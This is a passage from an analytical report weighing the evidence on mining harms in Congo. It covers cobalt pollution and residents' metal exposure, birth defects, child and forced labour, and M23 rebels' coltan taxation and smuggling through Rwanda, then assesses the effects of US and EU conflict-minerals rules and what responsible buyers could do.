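Artisanal miners face a more immediate danger from collapses and landslides. On 15 November 2025, a makeshift bridge collapsed at the Kalando mine in Lualaba, the province around Kolwezi, and killed at least 32 people. A state agency for artisanal mining said that gunfire from soldiers guarding the site had caused a panic. On 28 January 2026, a landslide hit the coltan mines at Rubaya, in the rebel-held east. A spokesman for the rebel-appointed governor said that more than 200 people had died, including children and women who sold goods at the site.

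Nobody keeps a reliable count of such deaths, and Kara says no estimate exists. He thinks more than a thousand diggers have probably been buried alive in Kasulo alone, where tunnels are up to 60 metres deep and have no supports or ventilation. Miners told his researchers that they don't talk about the deaths.

### Cobalt in the bodies of Kolwezi's residents

The best evidence on exposure comes from Kasulo. In 2014 a resident found cobalt ore under his house, reportedly while digging a latrine, and within months hundreds of men were digging pits between the homes. Toxicologists from the University of Lubumbashi and several Belgian institutions visited in November 2014 and May 2015. They collected urine from 72 residents, 25 diggers and 25 people in a similar nearby neighbourhood without mining. On the second visit they also took blood, in case dirty hands had contaminated the urine samples.

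Dust in the mining area contained 70 times as much cobalt as dust in the comparison area. Residents had about seven times as much cobalt in their urine as the comparison group. Among children the difference was more than ninefold, although the researchers say these children had not been working. The children's average was 193 micrograms per gram of creatinine, a substance laboratories use to correct for diluted urine. An American guideline for adults exposed at work sets the limit at 15 micrograms per litre, and numbers in the two units are roughly comparable. Blood tests showed the same pattern.

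The researchers also measured a chemical sign of DNA damage and found almost seven times as much of it in the children from the mining area. That result is less certain because it compares eight children with eight others, and the true difference could be from about 2 to 23 times. The study did not test whether anyone had fallen ill. High doses of cobalt can harm the heart, lungs and thyroid, but doctors would have to follow these children for years to find out whether it has harmed them in these ways.

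The researchers called Kasulo a likely worst case, because miners rarely dig up an entire residential neighbourhood. They also warned against concluding that industrial mines are cleaner, because in an earlier study they had found high exposure among people living within 3 km of industrial mines and smelters.

Their results on drinking water differ from Kara's, but both can be right because the samples came from different sources. The families in Kasulo mostly drank from municipal taps some distance away, and none of the study's samples exceeded World Health Organization (WHO) standards. Kara's team sampled rivers, lakes, streams and wells near the mines, and he reported concentrations of heavy metals between 10 and 930 times the WHO's recommended maximum. A family's risk probably depends a great deal on whether it can get tap water.

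### Pollution around the industrial mines

Newer research has focused on the large companies. In October 2025 scientists took samples in and around Kolwezi for Source International's *Rapport sur les Impacts miniers sur la qualité de l'air* (2026), an air quality study done with RAID, the Congolese group Afrewatch and the University of Lubumbashi. Other studies published with it covered water and sediment. RAID's *A deadly chemical trail* reports widespread pollution around the mines by substances linked to lung disease, nerve damage, cancer and reproductive harm. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC*, the studies concern mines run by CMOC, Glencore and Zijin, and CMOC and Glencore responded to the investigation.

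These studies strengthen the case that industrial mines pollute their surroundings, but "linked to" means only that the substances can cause such diseases. A single campaign of air sampling can't give a yearly average, and October falls around the end of the dry season, when there is a lot of dust. RAID and Afrewatch campaign against the companies they investigate, which is a reason to repeat the measurements, though laboratory results are easier to check than testimony.

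CMOC also faces a separate accusation from the Environmental Investigation Agency and the Congolese group PremiCongo. They report that doctors and nurses near the company's mines have treated a growing number of patients since 2023, according to a summary in Shinn (2026), *Chinese Cobalt Mine in DRC Causes Health Problems*. Thousands of people live within a few kilometres of the mines and a very large processing plant. More pollution could explain the increase in patients, but the population has also grown as migrants arrive looking for work. The health workers' records would be more convincing alongside figures from a similar town without a mine.

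Congolese smelter workers had an average of 190 micrograms of lead per litre of blood, according to *Toxic Metals in a Green Transition*, a report on a 2025 symposium in Munich. That is more than five times the reference level used for the women in Kabwe. Exposed men also had less testosterone than unexposed men and 2.6 times the odds of erectile dysfunction.

### Birth defects and children's development

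Many people in the mining region believe that pollution causes birth defects. Mongabay's *DRC mines might be poisoning pregnant women* (2024) reports that 56% of respondents in an investigation by RAID and Afrewatch said pollution was harming the reproductive health of women and girls. Women who wash ore at the Mutoshi mine told Kara's team about stillbirths and malformed babies. These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but mothers usually can't know what caused a malformation, and doctors often can't either.

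*Metal mining and birth defects* (Van Brusselen, Kayembe-Kitenge and colleagues, 2020) is the main attempt to test the belief. For two years, midwives in Lubumbashi phoned the researchers whenever a baby was born with a visible defect. The researchers compared 138 of these newborns with 108 healthy ones from the same maternity wards. They interviewed the mothers and measured metals in blood, urine, umbilical cords and placentas.

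The strongest link was with the father's work. Of the 123 fathers of babies with defects, 22 worked in mining, smelting, or the sale or transport of minerals, compared with 8 of the 105 fathers of healthy babies. Before adjustment, the odds of having such a father were about 2.6 times as high for babies with defects. After adjusting for other differences, Van Brusselen and colleagues put the ratio at 5.5, with a range of uncertainty from 1.2 to 25. The adjusted figure uses only 118 of the newborns because many records were incomplete. A few more fathers with such jobs among the healthy babies could have changed it considerably.

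The metal tests did not support the usual explanation, because babies with defects and their mothers had no more cobalt, copper, lead or arsenic in their bodies than healthy babies and their mothers. Cord blood in the cases with defects did contain more manganese and zinc, which the researchers could not explain. The study could have missed a real effect, since the samples were taken at birth, while most defects form early in pregnancy, and the healthy group came from the same polluted city. The researchers wrote that the simplest explanation was that these metals do not cause birth defects, but that a study of this design cannot establish causes either way.

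There is no clear sign that birth defects in Lubumbashi became more common. *Congenital malformations in Lubumbashi (Democratic Republic of Congo)* counted 72 visible cases among 12,320 monitored births in 2009, or 5.8 per 1,000. Registers from 63 maternity wards for 2013 to 2015, cited by Van Brusselen and colleagues, show 282 cases in 62,288 births, or 4.5 per 1,000. Record-keeping differed too much for this to prove a decline. But the 2013 to 2015 registers also show higher rates in health districts with a mine or smelter, which may be better evidence for concern than the metal measurements by Van Brusselen and colleagues.

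Research on children's minds is at an even earlier stage. For *Socio-Emotional, Behavior and Cognitive Disorders Associated with Exposure to Trace Metals* (2025), Bilonda Mbuyamba, Ngoy Mande and colleagues tested 30 schoolchildren in Lubumbashi and 22 in a village about 50 km away. The city children had more cobalt, cadmium and mercury in their blood, as expected, yet did better on several tests of memory and attention. On a behaviour questionnaire, 73% of the village children and 37% of the city children had borderline or abnormal scores. The village children were worse nourished and had less educated mothers, which probably mattered more than metals. A small comparison between rich and poor places can't isolate the effect of the metals, so the study doesn't show that they are harmless.

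### How many children work in cobalt mines

Children work in Congo's artisanal cobalt mines, but nobody knows how many. *China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and artisanal cobalt mining* (Gulley, 2023) collects estimates from campaign groups, companies and governments, including Global Witness, the World Bank, the producer Hanrui Cobalt and the German geological survey (BGR). Gulley, a researcher at the US Geological Survey, did not verify them.

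| Year | Who made the estimate | Children | Share of miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Global Witness | 24,000 | 40% |
| 2007 | World Bank | 60,000 | 40% |
| 2017 | Kara | 35,000 | 14% |
| 2018 | Hanrui Cobalt | Not given | 12% |
| 2019 | BGR | Not given | 19% |
| 2021–2023 | Kara | Not given | 9.2% of those surveyed |

If these estimates are roughly right, the share of children among miners has fallen a good deal since the 2000s, mostly because more adults took up mining. The estimates imply that the total workforce grew from about 60,000 in 2002 to about 250,000 in 2017, and the number of child miners also rose.

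Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. Some researchers count every child present at a mine, including toddlers whose mothers are washing ore. Kara's latest survey counts only those under 18 who work at least four hours a day and do not go to school. He writes that including working children who said they attended school would have almost doubled the figure. Under the international convention on the worst forms of child labour, nobody under 18 should do hazardous work such as mining, whether or not they go to school.

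Kara's team interviewed children only with a parent or staff from a shelter for former child workers present. That was the right thing to do, but it probably left out many children living on their own. Some older studies covered too broad a group, mixing cobalt miners with people digging for tin, coltan and gold farther north.

Kara's survey of 1,431 miners is the largest recent one, but its sample is not random. His researchers chose sites with help from local organisations, approached people there, and discarded many hundreds of unfinished interviews. He estimates that 273,000 to 314,000 people mine cobalt by hand. Applying his 9.2% to that total would give 25,000 to 29,000 children, or perhaps 50,000 counting those who also go to school. These figures are rough because nobody knows whether the people he surveyed are typical.

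### Are the children mining rare earths?

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes of children who crush the materials from which rare earths are extracted. Children do such work, but probably for other minerals. According to site studies that Gulley cites, about a fifth of the children at cobalt mines clean ore, a quarter sort it, and most of the rest carry it or do other jobs on the surface. Kara saw children stacking sacks of cobalt ore and digging in the wall of a pit. Children also work in coltan, tin and gold mines in eastern Congo.

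No comparable evidence shows that children crushing ore is typical of the rare-earth industry, in Africa or elsewhere. In China, most of the work takes place at large mines and chemical plants. Nigeria is one place where the claim could be true, since small-scale miners there recover monazite, a rare-earth ore, alongside tin. But Nigeria supplies very little of the world's rare earths. Leo, or whoever drafted the paragraph, probably used "rare earths" loosely for the metals in electronics, as many newspapers do. The moral point still holds, but companies that buy magnets need to look for different abuses than companies that buy batteries.

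### Disagreement over forced labour

Kara classified 36.8% of the miners in his survey as forced labourers. Two years earlier, Gulley wrote that recent studies had found no signs of forced labour in cobalt mining, citing research by BGR and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, among others. Sampling alone can't explain such a large gap.

Under international law, forced labour is work that someone has not freely agreed to and does under threat of a penalty. Kara used eleven warning signs from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. He counted someone as a forced labourer only if they experienced restricted movement, physical or sexual violence, and intimidation, plus at least three of the other eight signs, such as debt, withheld wages or excessive hours. As written, this test is stricter than the agency's guidance, under which a single sign can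 be enough.

The signs of forced labour are hard to apply because some of them, such as abuse of vulnerability and poor working conditions, could describe almost any very poor miner. About 69% of respondents said they would rather quit but could not, mainly because they had no other way to survive. Poverty alone is not forced labour. The evidence of coercion is clearer where soldiers beat miners, as at the Mashamba East site, or make them sell their ore cheaply, as at Kamilombe.

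The results also vary widely among the main sites in Lualaba, from 12.7% at Kamilombe to 60.9% at Tilwezembe, where the team interviewed only 23 people. At Shabara, where it interviewed 178, the rate was 52.2%. Kara suspects that some miners at Kamilombe were afraid to report violence. The same fear could have affected earlier studies, especially if officials or soldiers were nearby. His figure is good evidence that coercion is common at some mines, but it does not establish the rate for all of Congo. The survey did not find that a "majority" of cobalt miners were in forced labour, which was the claim in the headline of *DRC* (Kara, 2025), an article announcing the survey.

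Debt ties some miners to their work. In Kasulo, where diggers may need a month or more to reach ore, homeowners advance them money and then take half or more of the proceeds. Kara classified 31.3% of the 32 miners he surveyed there as in debt bondage, compared with 6.5% overall. *Formalizing Artisanal Small-Scale Mining Can Address Forced Labor Risks*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues for legal, supervised open pits, where miners reach ore on the first day and do not need a loan. Open pits also eliminate the deep tunnels.

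From 2017 the mining company Chemaf ran a trial "model mine" for artisanal miners at Mutoshi, promising an electric fence, safety equipment and fair pay. Kara found no electric fence, children on the site, and wages that went unpaid for weeks or months. But women and girls were safer from sexual violence, and better sanitation reduced illness. The project ended in 2020, and by the time of his survey the miners there had no safety equipment.

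Licensed mines also have labour problems. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes research, based on interviews with more than 30 workers at six large operations, that found continuing abuses, particularly of people employed through subcontractors. The interviews can show that abuses occur, but there were too few to show how common they are.

### What people gain from the mines

Mining also brings in money, and for some families it is the best income available. In *Mines* (2019), the economists Jan von der Goltz and Prabhat Barnwal studied communities near about 800 mines, using household surveys from 44 developing countries. They measured wealth by what families own, such as radios, bicycles or a solid floor. Households within 5 km of a mine became noticeably wealthier than those farther away, by about 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how widely household wealth varies.

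But health was worse near some of the mines. Anaemia among women was ten percentage points higher, and stunted growth among young children was five points higher, only around the kinds of mines where the economists expected lead pollution. Goldfajn can point to the wealth, and to the many mines where the researchers found no such harm to health. Leo can reply that buyers of the metal never see the harm to a family that has a new roof but an anaemic mother. The study covers mainly industrial mines, and an average across 44 countries may not describe Kolwezi, where both pollution and poverty are severe.

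Artisanal miners in Kara's survey earned an average of $3.28 for a working day of more than nine hours. Men averaged $3.52 and women $1.84. About 74% of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The miners' average is higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the poverty line is an amount per person, adjusted for local prices, while a miner's pay may have to support a family. Split between a miner and three dependents, the average pay is 82 cents each. Kara puts school fees at about $5 a month and says that many parents take their children out of school when they can't pay.

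Some miners earn more by accepting more danger. Miners in Kasulo earned an average of $4.77 a day. In the small sample surveyed there, about 41% said they liked the work, compared with 15% overall, and half had started for reasons other than survival. Yet 84% had a chronic illness or injury. A young man with four years of schooling may reasonably judge that no other work available to him pays as well.

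BGR (2019) concluded that artisanal mining does a lot to reduce poverty and raise local incomes, especially for people with few skills. Umpula and Dummett, who work for Afrewatch and Amnesty International, warn that an inaccurate story about "blood cobalt" could hurt the people it is meant to help if buyers respond by avoiding artisanal cobalt altogether. Their warning carries some weight because they have themselves exposed abuses in the industry. In Kara's survey, 88% of miners had started mining because they saw no other way to survive. If buyers disappeared, most would lose their income long before anyone offered them another job.

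### Which harms are well established

| Harm | Minerals and type of mining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted water, soil and dust | Copper and cobalt, both industrial and artisanal | Strong, from measurements at many sites |
| High levels of metal in residents' bodies | Cobalt, near artisanal pits and industrial plants | Strong, though the clearest study covers one extreme case |
| Deaths in tunnels and landslides | Cobalt and coltan, mainly artisanal | Strong that they happen often, but there is no reliable total |
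| Child labour | Cobalt, coltan, tin and gold, mainly artisanal | Strong that it exists, weak on numbers |
| Forced labour | Cobalt, artisanal | Good for some sites, disputed as a general rate |
| Birth defects caused by metals | Copper and cobalt | Suggestive at most |
| Radioactive and chemical waste from rare earths | Rare earths, in China and Myanmar | Strong there, very little from Africa |
| Children crushing rare-earth ore | Rare earths | Very weak |

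Leo's word "devastation" is fair for Kasulo, or for the Kafue after the dam failed, but too strong as a description of every mining district in Africa. He also dates the damage too late by tying it to the digital revolution. Belgian companies began mining copper around Kolwezi and Lubumbashi more than a century ago, and the state company Gécamines continued after independence with little concern for the environment. Even Kolwezi residents who lived away from the new pits had high levels of metal in their bodies, which the toxicologists attributed to those decades of mining. Mining for phones and electric cars has added to the pollution since about 2000, but nobody has measured how much of the metal in Kolwezi children's blood comes from recent mining and how much from waste left decades earlier.

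## Minerals, armed groups and buyers' rules in eastern Congo

Money from minerals helps armed groups in eastern Congo keep fighting, but it alone does not explain why the war began or continues. Cobalt and copper play little part in the war, although the AFP dispatch carried by Channels TV named them ahead of lithium and coltan among the minerals behind the violence. In Malabo, Leo made the broader claim that oil and mineral deposits often drive armed conflicts.

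### Two mining regions

Nearly all of Congo's cobalt and copper comes from the provinces of Lualaba and Haut-Katanga, in the south-east. The war is in North Kivu, South Kivu and Ituri, along the borders with Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi. Miners there, most of them artisanal, dig gold and the ores of tin (cassiterite), tantalum (coltan) and tungsten (wolframite), which traders call the "3T" minerals. Kolwezi, the main cobalt-mining city, is about 1,000 km from Rubaya, the most important coltan area. Congo's largest lithium deposit, at Manono, lies between the two regions, and the main dispute over it has been a legal one between companies and the state.

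The south-east has its own history of violence. Katanga tried to secede from Congo in 1960 with the support of the Belgian company that mined its copper, and soldiers still beat miners at some cobalt sites. But no rebel army is fighting for Kolwezi today. A company that wants to avoid paying for the war in the east should look first at its tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. AI processors may contain little tantalum, since Falk and colleagues found none in the one they took apart.

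### How the M23 earns money from ore

The strongest rebel group is the M23, or March 23 Movement, a Tutsi-led force that Rwanda supports. It took up arms again in 2021 and captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the Kivus, in early 2025. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from the Group of Experts, a panel that investigates breaches of Congo sanctions for the UN Security Council.

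The M23 seized Rubaya in April 2024. The head of the UN mission in Congo told the Security Council that trade from the area accounts for more than 15% of the world's tantalum, according to MyJoyOnline. She estimated that the group earned $300,000 a month from it. The experts later reported that the group collected at least $800,000 a month in taxes on coltan production and trade, and that a rebel "mining ministry" oversaw exports, according to allAfrica. The increase may reflect better information as well as higher taxes.

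The United Nations (2025) expert report, published in July, explains how the system works. Erasto Bahati, whom the M23 appointed governor of North Kivu, introduced taxes at mines and trading sites and chose which traders could buy ore. He also gradually removed diggers and traders whom the group considered hostile. Rebel fighters monitored the sites where miners wash the ore. The chosen traders smuggled the ore into Rwanda, where exporters mixed it with Rwandan ore and sold it abroad.

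Smuggling matters because Rubaya's ore can no longer be sold openly. The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), an industry scheme, tags sacks of ore so that buyers can tell which mine the ore came from. It suspended tagging in the territory around Rubaya in two stages, in December 2023 and May 2024. Once the ore is smuggled into Rwanda and mixed with local production, foreign buyers have trouble telling the two apart.

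The rebels fraudulently exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan to Rwanda in 2024, which UN experts called the worst contamination of the region's mineral supply chains on record, according to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025). Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reported that smugglers took 195 tonnes of minerals across the border in the last week of March 2025 alone, often at night. It also named a Rwandan exporter, Boss Mining, whose operator replied that everything the company bought complied with international guidelines.

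Rwandan authorities declared that the country produces 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T ores a year, a figure the experts said was inflated to disguise smuggled minerals. Rwanda's own statistics institute and independent geological studies contradicted the figure, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. A government spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, answered that Rwanda has a regulated mining industry and has invested in processing, unlike eastern Congo. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out Rwanda also exporting smuggled Congolese ore.

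The M23 has since spread into South Kivu. In November 2025 about half of the province's cassiterite and coltan, and more than two-thirds of its wolframite, came from land the group controlled, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025). At Lomera, where prospectors found rich gold deposits in January 2025, the rebels replaced the state's mining officials with their own office within weeks. They took 30% of the price of ore at the pit, checked the ore's quality and counted what porters carried to the crushing mills. More than 5,000 people were mining there in the first half of the year.

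The smuggling continued into 2026. In July, AP reported the experts' latest findings that exporters linked to Rwanda dominated the economy in rebel-held areas. In September, Amnesty International accused M23 fighters of abusing artisanal miners and said that taking gold and coltan to Rwanda might amount to the war crime of pillage (allAfrica, *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda*, 2026).

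### The other armed groups

The M23's opponents also profit from minerals and trade. Congo's army relies on the Wazalendo ("patriots"), a loose collection of militias that the government paid $300,000 a month through the North Kivu governor's office in 2025. In South Kivu, these militias ran a growing network of roadblocks where they charged travellers prohibitive fees and attacked some of them. The UN Group of Experts also found that most of the province's gold mining took place in areas that the army and the Wazalendo controlled.

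*Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) goes further, arguing that the M23 and the forces fighting it belong to a single criminal economy. Behalal, who works for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group in Geneva, says the Ugandan army has secured roads that gold traffickers need, and that some of its members have been accused of joining the trade. He also describes Congo's use of private military companies. Erik Prince, the American founder of Blackwater, has a contract with Congo's finance ministry and deployed to Uvira in January 2026 alongside Congolese special forces. Each of these groups has some reason to want the insecurity to last, but that does not make them equally responsible for it. UN human rights monitors recorded far more killings by the M23 than by anyone else in mid-2025.

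Minerals probably do not pay for the whole war. The M23 announced that almost 16,800 new fighters had finished training in September and October 2025. Rubaya's coltan taxes, at $800,000 a month, would come to about $48 a month for each of these fighters, before any spending on food or ammunition. The group has other income, including gold and road taxes, but it also depends on Rwandan soldiers, drones and missiles that taxes on miners could not pay for.

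### The war at the end of 2026

Fighting worsened in early December 2026. The M23 now belongs to the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation (FRN), a rebel coalition led by former president Joseph Kabila. ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026) reports that the rebels took the town of Luvungi and advanced towards Uvira, near the border with Burundi, and that at least 6,000 people fled into Burundi. Government forces tried to push the rebels out of the Ruzizi plain on 2 December, according to allAfrica's *Reprise des combats entre FARDC et FRN/M23 dans la plaine* (2026). Three days later the International Contact Group, a group of governments that follows the conflict, called on the FRN to stop its advance immediately and on all sides to resume talks (Radio Okapi, *Le Groupe de contact international appelle le FRN à stopper son avancée*, 2026).

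A different rebel group, the Convention for the Popular Revolution, is active farther north in Ituri. On 24 November it said it would halt its advance on Bunia, the provincial capital, and leave areas it had just taken, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo rebels announce pullback after heavy fighting near key eastern city* (2026).

Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025, which their presidents confirmed there on 4 December. Rwanda was to withdraw its troops, and Congo was to disarm the FDLR, a Hutu rebel group that includes people who took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Separately, the Congolese government and the M23 have been holding peace talks in Qatar and have agreed on a ceasefire.

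Neither process has stopped the war. The UN experts estimated that Rwanda had 14,000 to 18,000 soldiers in the Kivus in late 2025, saw no significant withdrawal afterwards, and found that Congo's army was still working with the FDLR, according to AP. Rwanda denies backing the M23 and says it is defending itself. The first mission to verify the ceasefire of November 2025 began work only on 24 August 2026, two analysts wrote in allAfrica's *Will Monitoring of Eastern DR Congo's 'Ceasefire' Improve Compliance?* (2026). In October the UN envoy Huang Xia told the Security Council that a real ceasefire was still hard to achieve, according to allAfrica's *« Un véritable cessez-le-feu peine à se concrétiser », déplore Huang Xia* (2026). The Council expects the experts' next report by 30 December.

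### What happens when mineral prices rise

Armed men may be near a mine for other reasons, so their presence does not prove that the mine caused the fighting. Economists try to test whether minerals cause violence by studying changes in world prices. A militia in Congo has little influence on the price of tin in London, so if violence near tin mines rises when the price does, the minerals are probably part of the cause.

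In *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), Berman, Couttenier and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 km across and recorded which squares had mines for any of 14 minerals, and where violence occurred, from 1997 to 2010. When the world price of a mineral rose, violence increased in the squares that produced it compared with the others. They calculated that the long rise in mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over those years.

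They also found that armed groups that gained control of a mining area became more likely to fight elsewhere afterwards. The M23's expansion after it took Rubaya fits this pattern, though Rwandan troops were also critical. The quarter is an upper estimate, so most of the violence had other causes. The mine data also cover mainly large industrial mines, while those that armed groups tax in eastern Congo are mostly artisanal.

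For *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) sent teams to several hundred mines and villages in eastern Congo. They worked with residents to reconstruct which armed groups had been there in each year since the 1990s and what those groups had taxed. He then looked at two price changes. The price of coltan rose about sixfold in 2000, when electronics makers suddenly wanted more tantalum, and soon collapsed. Gold became much more expensive later in the decade.

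Armed groups responded differently to rising coltan and gold prices. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so when its price rose, they settled at the mines, taxed the ore as it left and protected the site from other groups. Miners can hide gold in a pocket, so when its price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and taxed people there instead. The M23 may have found a way around this difficulty at Lomera, where its agents taxed the gold while it was still in heavy sacks of ore.

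Residents were often better off with an armed group that settled and taxed them than with raiders who took everything and left, because a group that plans to keep collecting taxes has a reason not to ruin the miners. A 30% tax under armed guard is still extortion. But stopping the mineral trade can remove the group's reason for restraint while its armed men are still there.

### Land, citizenship and Rwanda

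Many specialists on Congo think minerals get too much of the blame for the conflict. In September 2014 about 70 researchers and campaigners, many of them Congolese, published an open letter arguing that minerals help prolong the conflict but did not cause it. They pointed instead to struggles for political power, access to land, and disputes over who counts as Congolese. They cited an internal UN assessment that linked only 8% of Congo's conflicts to minerals. That figure counts every conflict equally, however many people died in it, so the 8% could include a major war while many of the other conflicts could be small local disputes.

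The order of events supports them. Speakers of Rwanda's language have lived in the Kivus for generations, and others moved there under Belgian rule, but a 1981 law took citizenship away from many of them. Fighting over land and local power broke out in 1993 in Masisi, the territory around Rubaya. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Rwandan Hutus fled into Congo, including some of the killers, and Rwanda invaded in 1996. All this happened before the coltan boom of 2000. The M23 had also been fighting its present rebellion for more than two years when it took Rubaya.

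The M23 says it fights to protect Congo's Tutsis and defeat the FDLR (Mining Weekly, 2025). The UN experts have found evidence of political aims that go well beyond mining or taxing coltan. They describe a movement with its own administration and a long-term political programme, according to Radio Okapi's *l’ONU décrit l’AFC/M23 comme un mouvement politico-militaire aux ambitions politiques* (2026). Their 2025 midterm report said the M23 had replaced customary chiefs, who have a large say over land, destroyed land titles, and brought in people it described as returning Congolese refugees.

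But the same panel rejects Rwanda's explanation that it is only defending itself. The experts concluded in July 2025 that Rwandan operations did not mainly aim to defeat the FDLR. People close to the Rwandan government told them that its final aim was to control Congolese territory and natural resources. The experts also listed what Rwanda had gained through the M23: access to minerals, fertile land, a much weaker FDLR and political influence in Congo. It is hard to see how anyone could measure which of these matters most to Rwanda's leaders.

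Minerals therefore look more like a reason the war is hard to end than the reason it started. Leo's statement that mineral deposits "often" drive conflicts is defensible in that sense, and the price studies support it. AFP's version is weaker because it gives competition for minerals as the only cause and lists the wrong metals first.

### The American and European rules

The United States Congress tried to cut off armed groups' mineral income in July 2010, in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law otherwise about banks and financial markets. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and applies to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Under the SEC's rule of 2012, a company works through three steps:

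1. It decides whether one of the four metals is necessary to make a product, or for the product to work.
2. If so, it makes a reasonable inquiry into whether the metal came from Congo or one of its nine neighbours, or from scrap.
3. If it has reason to think the metal was mined there, it investigates the source and the route from mine to factory, and publishes a report on what it did.

Congress expected publicity to change companies' behaviour, and did not forbid them to buy from Congo, or even from armed groups. The first reports came out in 2014. That year an American appeals court ruled that the SEC violated companies' freedom of speech by requiring them to say that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the third step.

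The European Union's 2017 regulation has applied since January 2021. It covers the same four metals but applies to firms that import ores and metals into the EU above a certain volume. These importers must set up a policy and a way to trace their suppliers, identify and act on risks, have independent auditors check the work, and publish an annual account. The rules apply to conflict areas anywhere in the world. A company that imports finished phones or servers has no duties under this regulation, even if the products contain tantalum.

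### After the buyers left

Many buyers left eastern Congo before the American rule took effect, because avoiding the region was easier than proving that a particular sack of ore had not funded a militia. Congo's government worsened the slump by banning artisanal mining in the Kivus and neighbouring Maniema from September 2010 to March 2011. A month after the ban ended, big electronics companies began requiring smelters to show where their ore came from, and few could do that for Congolese 3T minerals.

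In *More legislation, more violence?*, Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) estimated the law's effect on violence by comparing areas of eastern Congo with more and fewer 3T mines before and after it. In an area with an average number of such mines, the incidence of battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with pre-law averages. Parker and Vadheim (2017) had also found that looting increased and that battles shifted towards gold areas, where smuggling was still easy. As Sánchez de la Sierra's work would predict, some groups that had lived off taxes on coltan and tin turned to robbing people or fighting over gold.

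*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those in other villages, before and after the law. The data came from a national household survey in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths. The paper's most cautious estimate was that deaths in the first year of life rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births near those mines between 2010 and 2013. It also found signs that mothers had bought less health care for their infants, probably because their families had lost income.

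These studies can show that places with 3T mines suffered more than others, but they cannot fully separate the effect of the American law from that of the Congolese government's ban. The law, the ban and the smelter requirement all came within a year, and the M23 began its first rebellion in 2012. The infant mortality estimate also depends on a fairly small number of births near the mines, so the true increase could be well below 143%, though even half that would be alarming.

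Supporters of the law reply that these results describe the first few years. ITSCI gradually extended tagging to more mines, and buyers came back. Surveys by IPIS, a Belgian research group, found armed men at a much smaller share of 3T mines than of gold mines. Supporters also argue that no company should pay a militia just because the militia might behave worse without the money. That moral point is fair, but the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around informal gold mines. The seizure of Rubaya also showed that an army can undo years of tagging in a few days.

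### European law in 2026

EU lawmakers have passed several wider due diligence laws since 2021, but have delayed or weakened some of them.

| EU law | Who it covers | Minerals or goods | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict minerals regulation (2017) | Importers of ores and metals | Tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold | In force |
| Batteries regulation (2023) | Sellers of batteries, except smaller firms | Cobalt, lithium, nickel, natural graphite | Supplier checks postponed from 2025 to August 2027 |
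| Due diligence directive (2024) | Very large companies | All | Narrowed, and postponed to July 2029 |
| Forced labour regulation (2024) | Anyone selling in the EU | All | Sales ban starts in December 2027 |

The due diligence directive comes closest to what Leo asks for in his encyclical. As first adopted, it would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. After governments and business groups complained about the cost, negotiators agreed in December 2025 to limit it to those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. They also dropped a common European rule that would have let victims sue. The directive still covers the largest technology companies, but not many of the traders and component makers between them and the mines.

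Evidence has grown that Rubaya's coltan reaches well-known companies. In June 2026 the campaign group Global Witness published a year-long investigation that traced thousands of tonnes of it into the supply chains of technology companies and carmakers, according to allAfrica's *Le coltan de Rubaya au cœur d’un scandale international* (2026). Ecofin Agency's *Global Witness Investigation Traces M23-Linked Coltan* (2026) reported that the suppliers it identified had links to Apple, Microsoft and Sony. Because smelters melt ore from many places together, a link to a supplier does not prove that a particular phone contains rebel coltan, but a company that buys from such a smelter cannot easily show that its phones contain none.

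### What a responsible buyer could do

The evidence supports Leo's call for due diligence better than it supports a general refusal to buy. After 2010, many buyers treated "high risk" as a reason to leave a whole region, including mines without militias. Diggers and their children suffered much of the harm. In 2024, Apple similarly told its suppliers to stop using tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda because it could no longer rely on the checks there. Apple had a good reason, but its decision also shut out honest miners in both countries.

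Refusing to buy from particular mines is easier to defend. When a trader buys ore at Lomera under the M23's rules, three dollars in every ten go to the rebels. Buying that ore helps pay for the war, and by Leo's reasoning a company that does so knowingly shares the blame. But refusing sacks labelled "Rubaya" achieves little if the same ore arrives labelled "Rwanda". A serious buyer would check whether a Rwandan exporter's mines could plausibly produce what it sells, and press the smelters, since there are far fewer of them than mines or electronics factories.

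The divestment campaign that began at the Vatican targets mining stocks, not purchases of minerals. Artisanal miners have no shares for a church to sell, so divestment would not cause the sudden loss of income that eastern Congo saw after 2010. It would also do little about the M23, which earns its money from diggers and smugglers, not from listed companies. Churches that keep their shares in technology companies and carmakers can ask which smelters a company uses, and what it does for the miners when it stops buying from them. Leo's paragraph on supply chains covers the first question but not the second, and the infant deaths near the 3T mines are a strong reason to add it.

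## Corruption in African mining and the part played by foreign companies

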